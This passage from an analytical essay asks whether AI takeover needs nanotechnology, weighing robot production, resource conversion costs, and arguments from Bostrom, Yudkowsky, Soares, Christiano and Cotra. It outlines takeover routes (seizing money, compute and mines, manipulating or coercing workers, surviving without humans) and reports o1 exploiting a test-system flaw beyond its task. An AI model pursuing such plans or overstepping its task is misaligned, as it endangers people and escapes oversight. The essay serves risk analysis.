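Even with capable robots, production would start small. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. Most buyers wanted them for research or publicity, so that pace may not last. Output of industrial robot arms, which do useful work, was about 570,000 a year and doubling every eight years.

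The part that limits production most is the precision reducer, a gearbox that turns a motor's speed into force at a joint. If humanoids took the world's whole supply of the types they need, factories could build about 500,000 a year. Denain and Rivière imagine that demand surges at the end of 2027, as it did for American fighter planes in the Second World War, when production went from growing by a quarter each year to nearly tripling. They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

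Using Forethought's figure of six workers per robot, 10 million humanoids would do the work of 60 million people, about 7 per cent of the world's industrial workers. The forecast assumes that people manage the expansion and leaves out robots helping to build robots, so industry could probably expand faster with an AI in charge. But a new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere, and the first new factories would have to open before their robots could help build more.

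## Degrees of interchangeability

An industry that doubled every year would have to keep switching materials and energy sources, such as from copper to aluminium and from oil to sunlight, as the better ones ran short. Some of these changes would cost almost nothing and others a great deal. A yes-or-no answer to whether atoms are interchangeable leaves out that difference, so it helps to estimate the cost of each change.

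### The cost of a conversion

Let *i* be some matter that an agent already has, *j* a use for it, and *T* the technology available. The conversion cost is

$$c(i,j,T) = \frac{\text{cost of putting } i \text{ to use } j \text{ with technology } T}{\text{cost of the cheapest other way to get } j}$$

The numerator includes energy, time, wear on equipment and any ingredients that *i* lacks. A company would measure all of these in money, while an AI that bought nothing might measure them in energy or in whatever resource it was shortest of. When *c* is near 0, having *i* is almost as good as having *j*. When *c* is 1, converting *i* gains the agent nothing, and when *c* is above 1, the agent should not convert it. The three senses of "interchangeable" all apply here. Physics sets the minimum value of *c*, technology determines how far above that minimum it is, and comparing *c* with 1 shows whether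 the conversion is worth doing.

Turning refined copper into wire has a *c* of a few per cent, but extracting copper from granite has a much higher one. Ayres (2005), in *On the Practical Limits to Substitution*, puts the copper in a tonne of granite at 15 grams, worth about 15 cents at $10 a kilogram. If breaking down the rock took the 5,600 megajoules that Skinner's method implies, the coal alone would cost about $20, so *c* would be over 100. *c* would be lower for someone who could also use the aluminium and silicon.

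A resource is general to the degree that *c* stays low across many uses:

$$G(i,T) = \sum_j w_j \max\big(0,\; 1 - c(i,j,T)\big)$$

*w<sub>j</sub>* is how much the agent cares about use *j*, and the weights add up to 1. Each use contributes the share of its cost that having *i* would save, so *G* runs from 0 for useless matter to 1 for matter that could be turned to any use at no cost. Agents with different aims can get different values of *G* for the same matter.

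Conversions can also be chained. In *A mathematical theory of resources*, Coecke, Fritz and Spekkens (2014) take it as a basic rule that if A can become B and B can become C, then A can become C. Anything that easily becomes a general resource is therefore fairly general itself. Coal, for example, has few direct uses, but it can generate electricity, which has many.

In economics, substitutes are different goods that can serve the same use, whereas *G* concerns the different uses of one good. *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009) defines specific assets as those that lose productive value when moved to other uses or users, so asset specificity is roughly the opposite of generality.

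### Why no technology makes everything interchangeable

Atoms would be fully interchangeable if *c* were near zero for every pair of *i* and *j*. No technology described so far comes close. An iron bar contains no copper, so chemical methods such as molecular manufacturing and biotechnology would have to get all the copper for a cable from somewhere else, and *c* is at least 1. Even where the elements match, breaking bonds can keep *c* well above zero. Freeing a kilogram of silicon from silica takes 30 megajoules, which would cost more than a tenth of the price of furnace silicon, however good the equipment.

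Fritz (2015), in *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids*, gives a general formula for the most *y* that anyone can get from each unit of *x* when converting in bulk:

$$R(x \to y) = \inf_f \frac{f(x)}{f(y)}$$

Each *f* is a quantity that adds up when resources are combined and that no permitted conversion can increase. Each one sets an upper limit on the output, and the lowest of these is the actual limit. The formula allows for catalysts, which take part in a conversion without being used up, like a factory if wear is ignored.

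In chemistry, the number of atoms of each element is one of these quantities. Suppose the machine that was half iron and 1 per cent copper were built from granite instead of lunar soil. A tonne of granite has about 20 kilograms of iron, enough for 40 kilograms of machines, but only 15 grams of copper, which limits the total to 1.5 kilograms. Liebig's law applies the same calculation to algae, whose growth is limited by the element that is scarcest relative to their needs.

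The best argument that *c* could one day fall for every pair relies on nuclear reactions. An essay from the Cato Institute proposes that, given abundant energy and hydrogen, people could eventually use fusion to make any element. Building iron or copper nuclei out of hydrogen releases energy overall, but the difficulty is that heavier nuclei repel each other more strongly. Massive stars make iron at around three billion degrees, and nobody has a design for a machine that would do it in bulk.

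Money gets closer to full interchangeability than any machine does. Someone with a tonne of refined copper can swap it for about $10,000 worth of nearly anything on sale. Fritz asks when a single number for each resource, like a price, would fully determine which resources can be converted into which others, and calls this an "extremely strong requirement". Markets approximate it by moving goods between owners, which doesn't change how much copper there is and requires somebody willing to sell.

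### Seven resources and four technologies

The table gives rough judgements of *G*, since nobody has measured it. "High" means that a resource cheaply serves most uses, "medium" that it serves a broad family of them, and "low" that it serves only a few. Each column rates one technology alone, but an AI with nanofactories could also keep ordinary factories and use whichever worked better.

| | Today's industry | Fully automated industry | Advanced biotechnology | Nanofactories |
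|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | High | High | Medium | High |
| Granite | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Seawater | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Biomass | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Scrap electronics | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Refined copper | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Working chips | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |

Granite is a better raw material for automated industry than for nanofactories. Nanofactories would build mostly with carbon, and granite contains almost none. Ordinary smelting can extract silicon, aluminium and iron from granite, and these can make up most of a machine's mass.

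Granite is also a fuel, because it contains uranium and thorium. Weinberg (1959), in *Energy as an ultimate raw material*, called fissioning them "burning the rocks". A tonne of typical granite contains about 20 grams of the two elements. Fissioning all 20 grams would release as much heat as burning 50 tonnes of coal, over 100 times the minimum energy needed to reduce the rock to pure elements. (Natural radioactive decay, which Freitas dismissed, releases only about a quarter as much energy per atom and takes billions of years.) This would require breeder reactors, which few countries have ever run, and some of the uranium and thorium is in grains that are hard to dissolve. Solar panels are a much easier source of energy until land runs short.

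Electricity drops to medium for biotechnology because most cells can't feed on it. Engineers first have to turn it into light, hydrogen or sugar, which loses much of the energy. Seawater rates higher because marine algae grow in it, although they need extra phosphorus to grow much. Biomass is the natural input for biotechnology, since one organism or another can digest nearly any part of a plant.

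Refined copper is worth little in either of the last two columns because it poisons many microbes and the published nanofactory designs use little metal. Scrap electronics become more valuable under automation because the main obstacle to taking a circuit board apart is the labour. Recyclers now usually shred the boards and smelt them for copper and gold, but robots that cost little to run could test the parts and recover the good ones for reuse.

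Working chips can do any calculation, but they can't do physical work such as lifting a brick. In a fully automated economy, chips would control all the machines that do that work, so they would help with nearly everything.

### Energy is more general than matter

Every conversion in the table uses energy, but only some use copper. Energy from sunlight, coal or uranium can do the same work, whereas copper atoms have to come from something that contains copper.

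Bitcoin mining is a small test of interchangeability. Miners earn cryptocurrency by running warehouses of chips that repeat one kind of calculation, and many are now switching to AI. Bloomberg's *Bitfarms to Wind Down Bitcoin Mining to Focus on AI Data Centers* (2025) reports that one of the largest will stop mining within two years. Amir (2026), in *Cracks in the crypto world?*, describes a data-centre developer paying $500 million for a major stake in another miner to convert its sites. The buyers want the power connections. Fortune (2025), covering AI cloud company CoreWeave's $9 billion bid for a miner, cites a forecast that about 40 per cent of existing AI data centres would reach their power limits in 2027. According to PC Gamer's *Ever-opportunistic bitcoin miners in the US*, the miners keep the building, power supply and cooling but remove their mining machines, whose chips can do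 nothing else, and the AI company brings its own chips.

Electricity also has limits. It is expensive to store and has to be carried by wire, so a factory in Norway can't use power generated in Texas.

### Refined goods are easier to use and harder to repurpose

Each stage of processing makes matter better for some uses and worse for others. The processor in an H100 contains about a hundredth of a gram of copper, worth a hundredth of a cent. The finished card sold for tens of thousands of dollars, so it would make no sense to melt one down for the metal.

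In *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms*, Kermani and Ma measured how much value companies' assets keep in a forced sale, using estimates that some 400 bankrupt US companies had to file between 2000 and 2018. In the average industry, buildings, machines and other fixed assets would have fetched 35 per cent of their book value. Kermani and Ma attribute the losses to the cost of moving the assets, how customised they are, and how quickly they wear out. They calculate that assets with none of these problems would fetch about their full book value. Unsold stock would have fetched 64 per cent of its book value at companies that smelt and process metals, and 32 per cent at makers of electronic equipment.

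Car dealers' stock is an exception, since it would have fetched 88 per cent even though a car is far more finished than a steel beam. *Plasticity and Asset Specificity* (Klein 2007) draws a distinction that explains this, between assets specific to a use and assets specific to a user. A car has one main use but millions of possible users, and liquidation prices mostly reflect the number of users. An AI that seized a car factory would be a new user, very likely with a different use in mind, so the machines' narrow range of uses would matter more to it than the resale price suggests.

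### Bulk elements are more general than trace ones

Almost any rock will supply some of the 12 elements that Ayres counts as abundant, but trace elements take far more energy to extract from ordinary rock than from ore. For lead, Ayres estimates that it would take 40,000 times as much.

As with the lunar factory, leaving a trace element out of the design greatly increases output. Without copper, a tonne of granite would yield 40 kilograms of machines instead of 1.5. That isn't always possible, though. Phosphorus is among Ayres's 12, yet he points out that living things have no substitute for it.

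### Chips, land and distance

The chip company Taalas sells a processor, the HC1, with a single AI model, Llama 3.1 8B, built into its circuits. Its founder, Bajic, writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the HC1 runs this model nearly ten times as fast as the best alternative, costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the power. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* calls it a technology demonstrator. The owner can adjust how much text it handles at once and fine-tune it slightly, but can't load a different model.

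Whether the HC1 has one use depends on how finely one divides up its uses. It runs one model, but that model can translate, summarise and write simple programs, so the chip is much more general than a bitcoin chip. An agent that needed a stronger model would give all these uses little weight, so *G* would be close to zero. The chip's designers also chose to make it this narrow. Williamson notes that a designer can usually make a product less specific by giving up some performance, and buyers of ordinary AI chips accept that trade.

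Land is a different kind of problem, because people mostly want it for its area, position, sunlight and soil. A field can become a solar farm, a factory site or a road within a year or two, so *c* is low for many uses. But hardly anything can become land. Governments have filled in shallow sea, at great expense, to gain a few hundred square kilometres at a time. The formula for *G* leaves this out, since it counts only what *i* can become, not what can become *i*. People fight over resources that can be turned to many uses but are hard to make from anything else.

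People and an AI would also weigh the uses of land differently. Ayres asked whether people could make a barren planet habitable within 200 years using only sunlight, water and average rock. He concluded that they could not, because nothing people build can replace what land and plants do. One of his reasons was that photosynthesis was the only known process that could make hydrocarbons from carbon dioxide, but chemists have made methane from carbon dioxide for more than a century. His doubt about manufacturing a complete human diet without living things is harder to dismiss. An AI doesn't eat, so it could value the best farmland on Earth only as flat, sunny ground for solar panels.

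Some matter is easy to convert but in the wrong place. Certain asteroids are probably rich in iron and nickel metal, which would need no smelting to remove oxygen. But NASA spent over a billion dollars to bring back 121 grams of a rocky asteroid in 2023. The definition covers such cases if *i* and *j* each include a location. Asteroid metal then has an enormous *c* for a bridge in Ohio, but possibly a small one for a structure built next to the asteroid, if the machines to build it were already there.

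The same thing happens on Earth. Ayres reports that in 1986 oil companies burned off or vented about 5 per cent of the natural gas they produced, and 38 per cent in the Middle East, because there was no pipeline or local buyer. Some bitcoin miners have since taken their machines to remote oil wells to run them on such gas. This works because their product is data, which costs almost nothing to send. An AI that mainly wanted compute could likewise put its computers wherever energy was cheap, though a radio signal from the asteroid belt would take at least about ten minutes to reach Earth.

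## Which arguments about AI need nanotechnology

An AI that put its computers beside a remote gas well would use energy that already serves almost any purpose. The warning about atoms goes much further and combines three claims: that an advanced AI would want more resources, that it could take control of them, and that it would use the matter people depend on or are made of. The table gives the weakest technology that would support each claim. It splits the last claim in two and adds a condition, whether the AI could manage without people.

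| Claim | Weakest technology that would support it |
|---|---|
| An advanced AI would want more resources | Markets in which money already buys electricity, chips and labour |
| It could take control of them | Today's computer networks, plus people or robots to carry out its instructions |
| It could then manage without people | Ordinary mines, power stations and chip plants, fully automated |
| It would use the land, power and metals that people depend on | The same, grown to many times the size of today's industry |
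| It would use the matter that people consist of | A furnace, though each body would be worth only about as much as $3 of coal |

Nanotechnology would make all of this faster and would make poorer materials worth using, but none of the claims strictly requires it.

### Wanting more with ordinary machines

Bostrom qualified his argument about resources by writing that agents may often find gathering more isn't worth the investment if they lack the technology to acquire resources easily or to turn ordinary matter into "useful infrastructure". He added that the same may hold for an agent with equally powerful rivals, because the resources could already be taken by the time it tries to acquire them.

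Whether this limit applies depends on the return from using a resource. Granite and human bodies would return very little by conventional means. Ordinary industry could return a great deal if it needed no workers, since Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. At that rate, an AI that invested a thousand tonnes of machinery would have about two thousand a year later. It would decline to invest only if it needed the resources immediately or expected to lose them. Even before full automation, an AI would want money, chips and electricity for the same reasons that companies do.

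The case is weaker for an AI with modest goals. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, he says, it might keep gathering resources forever to recheck the count, if there were "no relevant cost" to doing so. Mining that used a lot of resources wouldn't deter such an agent, because it has no other use for them. But it might be deterred by the risk that people would notice the mines and switch it off, and an AI that depended on ordinary construction would run that risk for years.

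Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their book, that an AI will probably have many goals, and that a single goal it can never fully satisfy is enough to make it want everything. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, adds that companies train their AIs to be persistent because persistence solves hard problems. His example is a security test of OpenAI's model o1. The software o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so the model found a flaw in the test system, started the software itself and had it print the answer. This shows persistence on an assigned task, but it doesn't show an open-ended desire for resources.

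### What the formal model takes for granted

The theorems of Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention no particular technology, but their definitions include Bostrom's limit. At each step, the agent in their model divides a pool of resources among the regions of the universe and acts in each region with its share. Any resources it gets back from the regions go into the pool for the next step. The agent judges a plan only by how the universe ends up.

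Suppose people live in region *h*, and let *u* be the best result the agent can get elsewhere without using anything from *h*. If a cheap lunch in *h* (a plan that yields new resources and uses none up) would supply what a better plan *b* needs, then every optimal plan takes something from *h*. This is true even if the agent cares about *h*, as long as

$$U(b) > u + \Delta u_h$$

where Δ*u<sub>h</sub>* is the most that the state of *h* can matter to it.

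In the model, transport uses no resources. The agent can use whatever a region yields at one step anywhere at the next, so iron in the asteroid belt is as good as iron in Ohio. Delay carries no penalty either, because only the final state counts. A cheap lunch must also return everything the agent puts in at every step. Solar panels, the paper's own example, use energy first and return it later, so they fit the definition only if one step lasts as long as it takes to return that energy, which would be about 1.6 years by Binder's figure for present American methods.

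In the theorem, "taking something" covers any action that yields new resources, including buying copper or renting a desert, so it doesn't show that the agent would wreck the region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach that conclusion by adding the claim that a powerful enough agent could gain far more by rearranging the region than by trading with it.

A small change to the toy example shows the effect of conversion costs. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a bit in any region. It values bits set to 1, more in some regions than in others. If it places no value on region *h*, it burns nearly all of that region's bits.

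Now suppose that a share *k* of the energy goes on extracting and moving it. If energy came in small enough amounts, the agent would burn a 1 in region *h*, worth *w<sub>h</sub>*, to make 1s elsewhere, worth *w* each, only if

$$(1-k)\,w > w_h$$

An agent that places no value on region *h* will burn it whenever *k* is below 1. When *k* is 0.9, an agent will leave those bits alone if it values region *h* at least a tenth as much as its favourite region, and when *k* is 0.99, a hundredth is enough. So if conversion uses up most of what it yields, people are well protected from an AI that cares about them a little, but not from one that doesn't care at all, unless conversion uses up more than it yields.

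The AI's goals matter too. In the toy example, an agent that values region *h* fills it with 1s, regardless of what the people there would have wanted.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it implausible that stripping the Earth would use more resources than it yields, because the average square metre of land receives about 10 megajoules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 megajoules of chemical energy in living things. Ordinary machines can collect both. A power station burning the plants from that square metre would generate about 35 megajoules of electricity. A good solar panel in the same place would generate about 2 megajoules a day, and so would exceed that total in under three weeks. Present technology could therefore gain more from land than it uses, mostly from sunlight.

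### Taking control without molecular machines

An AI can control resources without converting them into something else. For example, it could control a copper mine by controlling the mine's bank accounts, its computers and the people who run it.

Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario relied on nanotechnology to take an AI from a laboratory to control of the world in about a week. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, he and Soares still write that a superintelligence could probably develop nanotechnology, because they see the problem as mostly one of thinking and don't expect the testing to take long. But they write that this guess "isn't critical to the argument". They left the analysis out of the book, and in its takeover story they deliberately gave the AI no general ability to build things with atomic precision, whether by ribosomes or by mechanosynthesis. They think humanity would lose to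 a superintelligence even if no technology allowed an immediate win.

This answers a years-old complaint. In *For FAI*, a 2013 LessWrong post (the initials stand for "friendly AI"), a doctoral student in computational materials science asked whether talk of molecular nanotechnology was harming the case for taking AI seriously. The student thought superhuman AI much more likely than programmable replicators, and pointed out that both together must be less likely than AI alone. Physicists might also dismiss the whole subject because of the nanobots. The student argued that the case didn't need nanotechnology anyway, because an AI cleverer than any politician could manipulate people, rig elections, make friends and kill its enemies.

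Yudkowsky replied by pointing to *Nanosystems*, and objected when the discussion moved from whether the physics was sound to whether mentioning it was bad publicity. Another participant took nanotechnology as one example of the dozens of things a superintelligence might invent. Someone who had tried to make a career in the field said Drexler had the physics right, but that Yudkowsky's claims about how easily an AI could build such machines went well beyond Drexler's.

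The student's point about probability holds only when nanotechnology is a necessary step, not one route among several. Suppose an AI has a 30 per cent chance of developing it in time, and would take over if it did. If there is no other way to take over, the AI's chance is 30 per cent. If conventional methods would work 40 per cent of the time when nanotechnology fails, the chance is 58 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it matters that Yudkowsky and Soares stopped relying on nanotechnology. Without it, though, an AI might hold power for years before it could do much with the planet's matter.

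Some other AI safety researchers similarly think an AI could earn or steal a fortune, break into most of the world's computers, and then hire, bribe, threaten or deceive people into doing whatever physical work it needed. Forethought stresses a slower path, in which people build robots and factories for ordinary commercial reasons and put AI in charge of them. Davidson and Hadshar note that many routes to a takeover involve new infrastructure of this kind, so faster industrial growth could make a takeover happen sooner.

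### The argument from land, power and money

Without any exotic technology, the argument for danger goes like this:

1. An AI acquires money and computing power, which already buy most other things.
2. It uses them to build power stations, mines, chip plants and robots, at first with human workers.
3. It puts most of the output into building more of the same.
4. This industry takes up land and gives off heat, whatever it makes.
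5. If nobody stops it, it eventually takes the land and the climate that people need.

In this version, people may die even though nobody wants their atoms. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to chimpanzees, which are endangered because people want the land and timber in their habitat, although hardly anyone wishes them harm.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in a discussion under Soares (2023), *But why would the AI kill us?* Soares had argued that an indifferent AI would burn living things for energy, and that if it didn't, people would freeze when the AI enclosed the Sun to collect its light. Christiano thought the more important and more plausible danger was that the by-products of rapid industrialisation would wreck the Earth's climate.

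Calculations for automated industry support him. If an AI's solar panels covered as much land as all the world's crops, its industry would use enough power to eventually warm the planet by about 1 °C, on top of the warming people have already caused. Doubling its power use twice more would raise that to 4 °C. The AI would have to decide whether to stop expanding long before then.

The heat comes from the amount of industry, whatever the technology. In the 2013 discussion, one participant designed a self-copying unit the size of a bus that combined nanomachinery with a mining scoop, a furnace, a metal printer and a power source. If the units doubled in number every week, they would cover the Earth in 44 weeks, but the participant suspected that waste heat would overheat everything first.

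An AI would have some reason to limit the damage for its own sake. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress at the research organisation METR, lists heating and pollution from AIs' own industry among the problems AIs would have to solve to survive. But machines can cope with much hotter and dirtier surroundings than food crops such as wheat can, so an AI acting only for itself would probably not limit the damage until well after people needed it to.

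### Would it still need people?

An AI that depends on human supply chains has a strong reason to keep people alive. Cotra calls AIs self-sufficient if they could keep running and making more copies of themselves after every human died. She points out that AIs that killed everyone before reaching this stage would destroy themselves too. This argument is strongest if nanotechnology is out of reach, because AIs would then have to automate an enormous number of ordinary jobs before they could do without people.

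In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee, 2026), Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, thinks there is less than a 10 per cent chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years. His middle estimate is 50 years. He expects robots to take over 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs, leaving people with tasks scattered across different places. If a mine in Chile needs someone to free a jammed part, that person has to be in Chile. Lee also suspects that if every chip worker vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

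Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. She expects companies to train AIs on this kind of unwritten knowledge because it is profitable, and expects later AIs to learn unfamiliar jobs quickly by trial and error. Her forecast differs from Lee's mainly because they disagree about robots. Lee points to a company whose delivery robots seemed to work well six years ago but still aren't everywhere.

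Even on Lee's forecast, an AI's need for human workers would give people little protection. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to keep today's AIs running, and Lee suggested a similar number for a society that an AI ran through human workers. Fifty million would be about 0.6 per cent of everyone alive. The AI would have to keep those workers alive, along with whoever fed and supplied them, but it would have no such reason to keep anyone else alive, and no reason to leave the workers free. Cotra thinks it plausible that AIs could take over and hold power while still depending on people for important physical work. Lee can imagine a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do as an AI tells them, a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes they wouldn't put up with it.

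People would also reduce the dependence themselves. Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence divides the process into stages. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines could keep it going alone, however badly. It reaches "parity" when removing the machines would do more harm than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output. At that point a worker isn't worth the cost of feeding or the trouble of managing. Chess has already reached this stage, since a human partner can only slow a strong program down.

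An AI might even survive without finishing the automation first. Suppose everyone died at once, leaving a single AI, as capable as von Neumann, running on one chip with its own solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The electricity grid would fail within days, but the panel would still power the chip. The robots could collect chips and panels from houses and data centres, and each working chip with a working panel would run another copy of the AI. Panels last about 30 years, and well-cooled chips can last for decades.

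The AI would have that long to start making chips again, and it wouldn't need ASML's machines. Electron-beam lithography draws finer patterns with much simpler equipment, but it is too slow for chip makers to use in bulk production. An AI in no hurry could make up for this by filling warehouses with the equipment. The plan is weakest at the start, because today's strongest models need many chips at once and no robot can yet keep another one repaired for years. An AI that took this risk would also be trading a working world economy for what was left of it, so it would have to want people gone very badly.

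### Would trade or restraint be cheaper?

If most matter is hard to convert to other uses, an AI loses little by leaving people alone. Christiano guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting wild places and honouring gods they don't believe in. He argues that even a faint preference for or against people would therefore matter more than the resources.

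Yudkowsky replies that an AI may not leave Earth its sunlight just because it could easily do without it. The Earth catches about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be $77, and his wealth is no reason to expect him to give you that. Soares adds that getting an AI to care about people even slightly is almost as hard as getting it to care properly. Christiano thinks this is overconfident, because minds tend to have messy preferences and there are many ways to care a little about the civilisation that made you. Nobody has evidence that settles this. But if Christiano is right about preferences, the bit example matters because the more resources it takes to use what people have, the less an AI has to care about them to leave it alone.

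However, an AI would give up little by leaving people alone only if it could collect most of the Sun's light, which takes far better technology than today's. An AI confined to the Earth and ordinary industry would lose about two months of growth, at one doubling a year, by sparing farmland, which is about 11 per cent of all land. It would lose much more by keeping the extra warming to 1 °C, because it would have to stop at about a tenth of the power that solar panels on all the land could supply. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth liveable would delay an AI by more like a month than a year. That seems reasonable if the AI can soon move its industry into space, but otherwise it would have to give up most of its possible growth. So, without advanced technology, an indifferent AI would be less of a threat to human bodies but more of a threat to farmland.

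Trade might protect people as long as they had something to sell. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia makes ten hot dogs in six hours and fifteen buns in four, while Sylvania takes ten hours to make either batch. If each country needs 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours alone and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

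Ricardo's result compares trading with not trading, and leaves out the option of taking Sylvania's land. It also assumes that keeping the Sylvanians alive takes nothing from Freedonia. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their numbers collapsed because their work was worth less than the hay they ate.

Ordinary technology would be enough to put people in the same position. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Covered with solar panels, that area would deliver about 80 kilowatts, enough for some 40 robots if each used 2 kilowatts for its motors and a chip like the H100. Once robots could do a person's job and growth was limited by land, an AI would gain more by using the land for solar panels than by using it to feed a worker. *Resources for Chapter 5*, in the supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares, makes the general point that "humans aren't the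 most efficient solution to almost any problem".

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) reaches a milder conclusion by a different route. He finds that as computing power grows, wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to do the same work, and workers' share of total income falls towards zero. Workers could still live well on a tiny share of an enormous economy, and people who owned land or companies would have other income. But all of this depends on the AI respecting people's ownership, and trade alone gives it no reason to do so once taking their property by force costs less than trading for it.

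Christiano expects billions of deaths in about half of AI takeovers, mostly for reasons other than the value of people's atoms. AIs at war with each other might seize whatever helped them grow a few days faster. A weak AI might carry out threats to make people back down, or kill them because it couldn't otherwise be sure of controlling them. Soares mentions a related motive, that people who had built one superintelligence could build a rival. Christiano thinks a very powerful AI could guard against people using very few resources, so killing them to remove a threat makes most sense for an AI that is only slightly ahead. An AI limited to ordinary factories with human workers is much more likely to be only slightly ahead than one with nanotechnology.
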